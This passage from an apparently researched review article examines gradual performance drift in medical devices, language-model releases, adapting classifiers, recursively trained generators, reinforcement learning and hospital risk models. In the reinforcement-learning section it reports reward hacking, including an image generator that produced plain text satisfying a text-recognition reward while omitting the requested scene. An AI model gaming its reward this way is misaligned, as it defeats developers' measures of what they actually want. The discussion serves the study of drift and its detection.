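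But the manufacturer writes this assessment before making the changes, so it can only predict their combined effect. Whether the plan prevents bio-creep depends on its acceptance criteria. A fixed criterion such as "sensitivity of at least 0.85" limits the total loss, while "no more than 2 points below the current version" would allow losses to accumulate over successive updates. Comparing each update only with the original device could also allow later gains to be lost, as in the second simulation.

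The official comparator can also change from one regulatory clearance to the next, though it stays fixed in between. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. According to IntuitionLabs, the predicate must at first be the version from before any changes under the plan, but a version that includes those changes can itself become a predicate after a later 510(k) clearance.

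Other rules slow this process. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the agency has warned it may not be able to authorise plans with "numerous" changes. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, a manufacturer that wants to revise its plan may need a new submission, which must summarise the changes already made. That summary would be more useful against bio-creep if it included the total change in performance since the first authorised version.

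China's regulator uses the last registered version as the comparator, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If retraining on new data causes a statistically significant difference in performance, the manufacturer must submit the new version for review. Otherwise, it can manage the update itself. Since the comparator stays the same until the next registration, the comparison includes the combined effect of small losses from successive updates.

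This rule is weak because a small test may fail to detect a real loss. Suppose the registered version finds 180 of 200 cancers and the retrained one finds 170 of another 200. The 5-point difference is not statistically significant, so the update would count as minor. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would reject the update, because the data do not rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

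### Release tests for language models

Developers of language models also replace one version with another, often without any regulator checking the result, and later tests have found regressions between released versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on two sets of requests: a *persistent regression set*, which stays the same from release to release, and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. They also propose a measure of the change between consecutive versions:

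D = the probability that versions t and t + 1 choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcome is the type of action the system takes, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising a payment. A high D identifies requests that someone should inspect, though the update may have corrected mistakes. D cannot detect a worse answer if the system still answers, so Abbas and colleagues pair it with scores for correctness. They have not tested their proposal in an experiment.

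D also needs a null test, which measures it between two runs of the same version. If those runs differ on 3% of requests, a D of 4% between versions is weak evidence that the update changed much.

Because D compares consecutive versions, it does not measure the total change since launch. If D is 2% at each of ten releases, the tenth version could differ from the launch version on anywhere from 0% to 20% of requests, depending on whether later updates reverse earlier ones or affect new requests. The developer could measure the total change by also calculating D against the launch version. This requires only the launch version's recorded outcomes on the persistent set, so the old model does not need to be kept running.

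Bio-creep can still happen with a persistent test set, because the passing score can fall while the questions stay the same. Suppose the launch version answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each new version may get up to five fewer right than the one before. After ten new versions, the score can be down to 900. If the limit is instead fixed at five below the launch score, every version must get at least 945 right. To protect later gains, the developer can also compare each version with the best earlier ones, but should allow for the highest of many scores being partly due to luck.

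A version can score well on the persistent questions because it has become fitted to them, so the developer also uses a fresh set. Comparing releases on the fresh set requires running the older versions too. If a supplier has withdrawn those versions, the developer can still compare releases using their saved answers to the persistent questions. If the scoring method changes, the developer can rescore both old and new answers with the same method.

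## Experiments with models that keep learning after release

An approval policy can check an update only if the update arrives as a separate version. Some systems instead adjust continuously to the data they receive, and nobody tests one state against the next. A decline can then become part of the model as well as the monitor's reference, because the model's recent output guides its next adjustment.

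### Following an object through a video

Visual tracking is a simple example. In the first frame of a video, someone marks an object, such as a car, and the program stores that part of the image as a *template*. In each later frame, the program looks for the region with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences from the template. The car's appearance changes as it turns or moves into shade, so the template slowly becomes outdated. Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker (2004) point out in *The Template Update Problem* that if the program tries to keep the template current by replacing it after every frame with the region just found, the template drifts off the object.

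Each match is slightly off, and the new template includes that error. The next match then adds another. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of half a pixel, the template is typically about 7 pixels off after 200 frames. If each error is 0.1 pixels but always in the same direction, the template is 20 pixels off after the same number of frames. A monitor that checks how well each match fits the latest template will not detect this drift, even if the template now shows mostly road.

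In an earlier conference version of the paper, Matthews and colleagues compared three strategies on a 972-frame video of a car. A tracker that kept the first template lost the car after frame 312. A tracker that replaced its template every frame did worse, drifting off the car by about frame 200. The third strategy, which followed the car to the end, uses both templates:

1. Starting from the car's last position, find the region that best matches the current template.
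2. Starting from that region, adjust the position to match the first template.
3. If the two positions are close, cut a new template from the adjusted position. If not, keep the current template.

The first template corrects the position every time, so small errors do not accumulate. The current template is still useful because it gives the search a closer starting point. The search moves in small steps and can get stuck on a poor match if it starts too far away. When Matthews and colleagues started the search from 50 randomly displaced positions in each frame, the combined method found the car far more often than the first template did alone.

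With a perfect search, the combined method would give the same result as the first template alone, so it still depends on the first template resembling the car. If the car turned to show its other side, the alignment in step 2 would probably fail and the template would stop updating.

### Classifiers that adapt to unlabelled images

A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on foggy ones. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts the model during use, without labels. An influential method, Tent, changes some of the model's parameters after each batch of images to make its predictions more confident. This helps while most predictions are right, but it also makes the model more confident in its mistakes, which then influence later adjustments.

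Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to show the long-run effect. They built a benchmark in which every image has two kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. One slowly becomes more severe while the other fades, and then a new pair replaces them. The researchers chose the severities so that a standard model without adaptation would stay at about 34% accuracy throughout on the easy level, 17% on the medium and 2% on the hard. Without this control, a fall in accuracy could mean that the images had become harder. Each run used 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous benchmark.

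Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" if its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Six of the eight existing adaptive methods they tested collapsed on at least two of the three levels. The table shows the average accuracy of some of these methods, in per cent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
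| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of the original weights at each step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb, which adds to ETA a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On the older, shorter benchmark, ETA reached 43.8%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation, and showed no sign of collapse. A developer who relied on that test would have released a model that later became almost useless.

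RDumb, the method that Press and colleagues proposed, restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. In separate tests, ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. Accuracy varied only between 46.0% and 46.7% for reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps, but fell to 42.1% when resets came every 125 steps.

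EATA's penalty also ties the model to its original weights, but less reliably. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium level, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. On the hard level, RDumb also fell below the unadapted model for one of nine networks, scoring 8.0% compared with 9.3%.

Press and colleagues also found that the weights grew very large in a model that adapted without resets, but only after accuracy had collapsed, so this growth would not have served as an early warning.

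### Resetting only when necessary

Newer adaptation methods have not removed the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran the benchmark with methods published up to 2025. PALM (2025) scored 1.6% on the easy level, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted model. CMF (2024) did well on the easy and medium levels but collapsed on the hard one. ROID (2024), which continually blends the original weights into the current ones, did not collapse and scored 12.5% on the hard level. Adding RDumb's periodic resets to ROID raised this to 15.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on the other two levels.

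Lim and colleagues reset the model only when it seems at risk of collapse. A collapsing model assigns almost every image to a few classes, so they measure how concentrated the predictions are in each batch. If the concentration is above its running average, they restore the original weights in some layers, starting with those nearest the output, where corruption from wrong predictions tends to begin. The further the concentration is above the average, the more layers they reset. A penalty then pulls the most important weights back towards their earlier adapted values, so the model recovers some of what it had learned.

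With ROID, this method reached 22.2% on the hard level. In a smaller test, the full method scored 21.4%. Resetting on a fixed schedule instead lowered the score to 17.2%, and resetting every layer each time lowered it to 16.0%, so both the timing and the extent of the resets matter.

The running average that triggers the resets could in principle rise along with a slow collapse and hide it. One protection is that any excess over the average triggers a reset, however small, and a steadily rising concentration stays slightly above its lagging average. This makes false alarms common, but they do little harm when the model readapts quickly. In one experiment, a more sensitive trigger even improved accuracy. The method also runs the original model on the same images, and updates the running average more slowly when the two models disagree more often. Every reset restores the weights of the original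 model, which stay fixed.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy immediately after each of RDumb's resets, and argues that no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. When Lim and colleagues randomised how long each corruption lasted, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their own method raised it to 21.6%.

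Returning to the original model can also hurt performance. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with a vision transformer on the hard level, every method with resets did worse than ROID without them. Its proposed remedy weakens the pull towards the original model when that model seems unreliable on the current images. Lim and colleagues found that resets helped with the same network type and difficulty level, with scores of 14.3% without resets, 25.7% with periodic resets and 28.1% with their own reset method. Their score for ROID without resets had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so differences between runs may explain part of the disagreement, and it remains unclear whether resets help this network.

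### Training on generated data

A model's output can also become training data, for example when a company trains its next language model on web pages that the current one helped write. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines *model collapse* as the decline of generative models when developers train successive generations on more and more generated data. It names three sources of error that build up: a finite sample misses some of what the model could produce, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

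How fast these errors build up depends on what happens to the old data. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the reference changes completely every time. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024), a standard source on this case, for the loss of diversity and of the distribution's *tails*, meaning rare cases. If developers instead add the new output to all earlier data, the original data stay in the training set. *Screening Collapse* also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for the finding that keeping the data can lead to very different results from replacing them.

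Suppose the first model fits a normal distribution to 100 real observations by maximum likelihood, the standard method. It then generates 100 observations for the next model to fit, and the process repeats for 100 more generations.

With replacement, each fit lowers the expected variance by 1%, because a sample varies slightly less around its own average than around the true average. After the original fit and 100 more, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 36%, of the true value. A common correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. The average also wanders, because each model's error carries over to the next.

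If the developers keep all the data, each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The kth fit lowers the expected variance by a fraction of only 1/(100k²), and these fractions add up to no more than about 1.6% over any number of generations.

| Training data after 100 more generations | Expected variance, share of true value | Typical error of the average, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
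| Only the latest 100 generated observations | 36% | 0.80 |
| All 10,100 observations, of which 100 are real | 98% | 0.13 |
| 10,100 real observations | 99.99% | 0.01 |

Keeping the data prevents collapse even though only about 1% of the final data are real. But the model is much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data, because the generated observations contain no new information about the world. It is also slightly worse than the first model, whose typical error was 0.10.

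Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model's error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of naturally generated data. The middle row of the table meets that definition, but it would not meet one that required the error to keep growing.

Proofs for simple models support the finding that replacing old data and keeping it have different effects. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation, the test error grows without limit if each generation replaces the earlier data. If all data remain, the model almost surely avoids collapse. This extends the result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues to inputs that vary between generations. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) derives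 a criterion that separates collapse from stability when a developer repeatedly fits a normal distribution to accumulated data. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions, and that stability depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

Developers can also add fresh real data to each generation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data makes a qualitative difference compared with full replacement. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of a common type of image generator, the model's distribution still gradually spread out when 10% of each round's data were fresh.

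These results are compatible, because a small share of real data can stop the error from growing without limit and still leave it unacceptably large. Suppose each generation adds an error b in the same direction, and a share α of its training data is fresh and real. The real data remove a share α of the inherited error, so the total settles at b/α, the same formula as for the lag of a running average. With 10% real data, the error settles at ten times what one generation adds, and with 1%, at a hundred times.

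Generated data and inherited weights can each cause drift. *SIGMA* (2026) separates the two in experiments with language models. In one set-up, each generation starts from the same base model, so only the training data change. In another, each generation starts from the previous generation's weights, so both the data and the starting weights change. Both set-ups use a frozen evaluation, so any measured drift comes from the model rather than the test.

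*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* shows that attackers can also change the data slowly so that a retrained detector accepts what it once flagged.

### Small steps and total distance in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually takes place before release, but it can continue for thousands of updates, each starting from the model the last one produced. The language model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible responses. Two common safeguards limit how the policy changes, each relative to a different reference.

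One method limits how far the model can move in each update. The training algorithm calculates the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy just before the update. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at the chip company NVIDIA that limited this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.4. Beyond the limit, the model gains nothing by moving further in the direction that the score rewards. The policy used for comparison changes with every update.

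The other safeguard limits the total distance from a *reference policy*, usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P is the new policy, Q is the reference and the sum covers all possible outputs x. It is zero if the two are identical, and it is large if the new policy often produces outputs that the reference considered unlikely. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

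Limiting each step does not limit the total distance much. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages d apart have a KL divergence of

KL = d² / (2σ²)

If every step shifts the average by the same amount d in the same direction, k steps shift it by k·d, and the divergence from the start is k² times that of one step. With a divergence of 0.001 per step, the divergence after 100 steps is 100² × 0.001 = 10, whereas adding up the 100 separate divergences would give only 0.1. The overlap between the starting and current distributions falls from about 98% after one step to about 2.5% after 100.

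How far the policy drifts depends on whether the steps go in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, the expected divergence after 100 steps would be only 0.1. But a reward that consistently favours the same change keeps pushing the policy the same way.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use the general result that KL divergence is approximately quadratic for small changes in a model's weights, so doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence. The approximation becomes less reliable as the change grows, so the figure of 10 is exact only for the normal distributions, not for a language model's policy.

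### What happens when the fixed reference is too weak

A model must change to improve, so a large distance from the original model does not by itself mean that quality has fallen. Distance becomes a problem when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, because the model can then raise its score by exploiting the measure's flaws. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a typical pattern. The reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but the KL divergence from the original model keeps climbing and scores on separate test questions fall, usually between steps 100 and 300. Someone who watched only the reward would keep the worse model. Verma recommends a KL penalty weight (β) of at least 0.001 and warns that refreshing the reference model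 weakens its connection to the original model's abilities. Unless the algorithm is designed for a moving reference, Verma prefers to keep it fixed and strengthen the penalty or stop training earlier.

In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the speed at which the reference is updated affects training. They trained an image generator to write legible text, with a text-recognition program providing the reward. Their method uses a moving reference to keep learning efficient and a fixed one, based on the original model, to limit the total drift. When the moving reference followed the current model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The generator ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left out the rest of the requested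 scene.

The final version of their method raised text accuracy, the reward used in training, from 0.59 to 0.92, while a separate measure of human preference stayed at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method that also uses a moving reference, would have looked better on the reward alone because it reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but its preference score fell to −0.81.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a stronger pull towards the fixed reference slowed training, although it generally produced better-looking images. They reduced the slowdown by weakening the pull for images with low rewards, where the model still had much to correct. The original generator produces much better images with a technique called guidance, so they used the guided version as the reference. Without guidance, a strong pull could have moved the model towards poor images, much as a reset can return a classifier to weights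 that do badly in current conditions.

### The case for moving the reference

A fixed reference penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones. As training continues, the penalty can grow until it cancels most of the reward's effect. Liu and colleagues observed this in a long training run of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model, although their β was only 0.0001, a tenth of Verma's minimum. They responded by occasionally replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarting the optimiser, the part of the training program that tracks statistics of past updates.

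The researchers did a reset mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. In the first stage of training, performance on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, it recovered and validation scores continued to rise. Over the whole project, which used about 16,000 GPU hours, scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

This is good evidence that a model can keep improving after its developers reset the reference, but weaker evidence that the reset caused the improvement. Each reset also restarted the optimiser, and some stages introduced new data, a new penalty or more responses per question. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format, since the original model often failed easy puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong place. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks used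 in the final evaluation, so those scores may be slightly too high.

The resets removed the fixed limit on how far the model could move, but the researchers still had a fixed test of its performance. They used validation scores to help decide when to intervene, and the correct answers to the validation questions stayed the same as the model changed.

*FABSVer* (2026) reports a similar obstacle in mathematical training. Late in the run, the reward rose slowly while the KL divergence barely increased, which suggested that the fixed reference was limiting further improvement. Its remedy also replaces the reference with the current policy at certain points, which resets the measured divergence to zero. The new baseline absorbs the earlier drift, so a model that was far from its old reference now counts as unchanged. If five stages each end at a divergence of 1 and all move in the same direction,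 the square rule for normal distributions gives a divergence of 25 from the original model, but the monitor never shows more than 1. A developer who wants to use resets can keep the original model and measure the divergence from it separately, without using that figure as a penalty.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually instead, as a running average of the model's weights. Their equations, which assume that the reward's push changes very slowly, show how this differs from a fixed reference. Suppose the reward alone would move a weight by 0.01 per step, and the penalty pulls it back by 1% of its distance from the reference. With a fixed reference, the weight settles at a distance of 1, where the push and pull are equal. If the reference also moves 1% of the way towards the model at each step, the gap settles at 0.5 and both keep moving by 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, the weight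 is about 5 from where it started. A moving reference therefore limits the speed of drift but not the total, which a fixed reference can limit.

On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the method scored 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for standard training. The method also calculated the KL divergence in a new way, so the moving reference may explain only part of the improvement.

Even a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference limits only the kind of change it measures. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) tracked two kinds of divergence from the original model during training. Divergence in the model's responses, which the penalty controlled, stayed nearly flat, while divergence in the probabilities the model assigned to the questions kept rising. The paper proposes a second penalty to limit the rising divergence, because monitoring only the responses would have made the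 model look stable throughout.

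## Field studies of prediction models in use

Many prediction models in hospitals and businesses stay as they were at launch while patients, customers and working practices change. Researchers can apply such a model to years of stored records and compare its predictions with what happened. Since the model is constant, any decline in performance must come from changes in the data or the task.

### Two early studies

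Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how prediction error changed after launch on 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four types of model on each dataset (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and neural network). For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 launches at random dates. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, used it to make predictions for a later period, and compared its squared error with that at launch. They found some form of degradation in 91% of the combinations.

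The 91% figure includes models whose typical error stayed low while their errors became more variable, so it doesn't mean that 91% of deployed models fail. Squared error also grows with the quantity being predicted, so if a share price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, so their results don't measure how common slow decline is compared with sudden failure. In their results, the choice of model mattered. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then quickly got worse, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

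In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on records of admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on records from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but the risks they predicted became too high.

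### How ranking can hold while risks go wrong

The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome.

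Suppose a model gives 800 patients a 5% risk of kidney injury and 200 patients a 20% risk. In the launch year, 40 patients in each group develop it, as predicted. Some years later, better care has halved everyone's risk, so 20 in each group do. The AUROC is 0.66 in both years, but the predicted risks are now twice the real ones. If doctors give a drug with side effects to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they now give it to 200 patients whose real risk is 10%.

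Something similar happened in the veterans' hospitals, where the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% while the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. All seven models overpredicted, but the excess kept growing only for the regression models and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also found less drift in those two types when they predicted deaths within 30 days of admission, although one form of regression did about as well as the random forest.

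Van Calster and colleagues also describe a larger decline in the calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers applied it to 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Patients were getting older and sicker, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare were improving. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

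Predictions were therefore about 1.4 times too high at first and 2.7 times too high ten years later. If this excess grew steadily, it grew by about 7% a year. In a hospital with 1,000 operations a year, a yearly change of that size is about 0.3 standard errors, so a monitor that compared each year with the one before would almost never raise an alarm. But calibration has a fixed standard, because predicted and observed deaths should match every year. In the final year, the model would have predicted 76 deaths at this hospital and 28 would have occurred, a gap of more than 5 standard errors.

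### Two recent hospital studies

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a veteran's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version trained on 2016 data and in use since January 2019. They applied its original formula to more than 5 million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020. The table shows how many veterans were hospitalised or died within 90 days, overall and among the tenth with the highest scores.

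| Scores from December | Outcome, all veterans | Outcome, highest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018 and associated the later decline mainly with the pandemic. The dates only partly support this. The largest fall, 2.7 of the 4 percentage points, came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Most of the 90 days after the December 2019 scores had passed before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals in March 2020. The two shorter periods that Kolla and colleagues compared, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, leave out this fall. Something else probably changed during 2019, but we can't tell from yearly scores what it was or how suddenly it happened.

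The model remained almost as good at identifying veterans who would have the outcome. The highest-scoring tenth included about 48% of all outcomes in both the first year and the last. But the same number of veterans received a high score while fewer had the outcome, so there were about 18,000 more false alarms by the end. The AUROC also stayed stable, although the predicted risks became unreliable for the veterans at highest risk.

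Staff could easily have missed this. The score is a veteran's percentile among current patients, so a score of 90 means the top tenth, however ill that tenth is. The health service also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who received this care, the share who were false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

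*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports a more gradual decline in four systems at one large healthcare organisation. The systems did not change during the 18 to 24 months of the study, which compared their performance in use with their performance in tests before launch. The table gives the values before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that. As in the loan study, the ideal calibration slope is 1.

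| System predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

When the slope is 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold. In the first two systems, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, when the AUROC had hardly changed. In the scan system, however, ranking declined early and the slope fell less than in the others.

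Kopanitsa links the decline to data arriving later and to more inputs being missing when the systems made their predictions, particularly recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. These problems were more closely associated with poor calibration than changes in the patients' demographics were. The association does not prove a cause, because many things change together in a hospital over two years. The initial drop may partly reflect a difference between test data and live data rather than a decline over time, but that difference does not explain why performance continued to fall after the first six months.

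### How common slow decline is

The frozen loan model in *Which Loans, Not How Many* took about ten years to fall to a calibration slope of 0.76, while two of Kopanitsa's medical systems fell further within two years. Models can therefore decline slowly at very different speeds, and a monitoring interval that suits one may be much too long for another.

Some declines are sudden. Kolla and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis model that produced more alerts early in the pandemic. A new coding system or device can have the same effect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, other personal characteristics and how the hospital had processed them, including the type of scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A model that relies on signals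 such as scanner type could fail on the day a hospital replaces its scanner. The hospital knows that date and can compare results before and after it, but a slow decline has no such date to use for comparison.

In these studies, models often lost calibration slowly, and less often lost their ability to rank patients by risk. EuroSCORE and the kidney models ranked patients about as well after roughly a decade, though their predicted risks drifted. None of the studies followed a representative sample of models in use, so the true frequency of either problem is unknown. Annual figures can also make a sudden change look gradual. Davis and colleagues noticed periods of rapid drift during their nine-year study, and advise hospitals to update models in response to such periods instead of only once or twice a year.

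In all the hospital studies, researchers discovered the decline by reviewing stored records. None of the studies describes an alarm that revealed it at the time.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Detecting a decline sooner requires knowing the outcomes. In Kopanitsa's systems, staff know within 1 to 3 days whether a patient went to intensive care. Confirming sepsis takes 3 to 14 days, and confirming a diagnosis in a specialist clinic takes 2 to 8 weeks.

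Outcomes for the scan system take up to 30 days to arrive, but its AUROC fell by 0.07 over many months, so only a small part of that fall would have happened during the wait. Labels that never arrive are a more serious problem. At the retailer Trendyol, outcomes such as returned orders come slowly or not at all, and the live data that Pullu and colleagues used did not include them. They had to construct an artificial outcome and add artificial drift, so their trial could not show whether the live system had declined.

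Using a model can also remove the labels needed to check it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses letting a program report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find mistakes by comparing reports with a radiologist's reading, but these X-rays would no longer have one. The paper suggests that radiologists still read a random selection of the X-rays that the program classifies as normal. This takes up some of the time saved but gives an unbiased estimate of how often the program misses disease.

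Kopanitsa recommends using signs that can be measured before outcomes are known, such as missing inputs and late data, as an early warning, and checking calibration once the outcomes are known. These signs should also be compared with a fixed baseline, since the share of missing inputs can rise slowly too. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a similar approach for X-ray programs. It uses a cumulative sum with limits set in advance to detect whether a program has begun to report a finding more or less often. The method adjusts for patients' age and sex, but it can't fully separate a change in the program's accuracy from a change in how ill the patients are.

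### Predictions that change the outcome

Even prompt and complete labels can mislead if staff act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for a group of patients. Doctors treat them early and prevent half the cases, so 10% develop sepsis and the model appears to predict twice the real risk. If the hospital then lowers the prediction to 10%, doctors who treat only patients above 15% will stop treating this group, and its risk will return to 20%.

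The same effect can hide a decline. If the group's untreated risk rises to 30% while the model still predicts 20%, and treatment prevents a third of the cases, then 20% of the patients develop sepsis and the model looks perfectly calibrated, although it now underestimates the untreated risk.

The underlying problem, as Van Calster and colleagues describe it, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model called T-MACS, warns that using a model can also change which patients it sees and how their characteristics relate to the outcome. A hospital could measure the untreated risk by hiding the score from doctors for a few randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify if the score saves lives. Missing inputs and data delays are easier to interpret because a hospital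 can record them before anyone acts on the prediction, but, as Kopanitsa acknowledges, they do not show whether the predictions are right.

### What recalibration repairs and what it hides

Many hospitals could correct drifting risk predictions through *recalibration*, which adjusts the predictions to match recent outcomes without replacing the model. The simplest form would multiply EuroSCORE's average prediction of 7.6% by 0.37 to match the observed 2.8%. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses it because it suits small datasets.

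There is a good case for recalibrating routinely. It needs little data, and patients benefit from correct risks even if nobody knows why the old ones were wrong. Where care has improved, as in heart surgery, the model's risks are out of date and recalibration is the right repair. Building a new model is riskier. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that a full refit on recent data alone discards all the older data and so can overfit a small sample. The T-MACS plan cites a comparison of ways to update EuroSCORE, in which many methods brought similar improvements.

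Recalibration can hide a fault, because it corrects the predicted risks whatever made them wrong. If a faulty connection stops delivering patients' latest blood pressure, recalibration can make the average prediction match the observed rate again, but it can't restore the missing information. The model will still be worse at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the calibration monitor will show nothing unusual. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it would not have recovered the AUROC lost in Kopanitsa's systems or changed which veterans were in the highest-scoring tenth.

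Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. A slow decline can look like a small shift each year but become a large, lasting one. For example, ten annual reductions of just under 7% halve every predicted risk. A hospital that recalibrates can still notice this if it records every correction and tests the original, uncorrected model each year. It should check the AUROC and the share of missing inputs at the same time, since recalibration repairs neither. If these are stable and the outcome has become rarer, better care or healthier patients are a plausible explanation. If they are getting worse, someone should inspect the data supply before adjusting the risks again.

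### Who monitors, and against what

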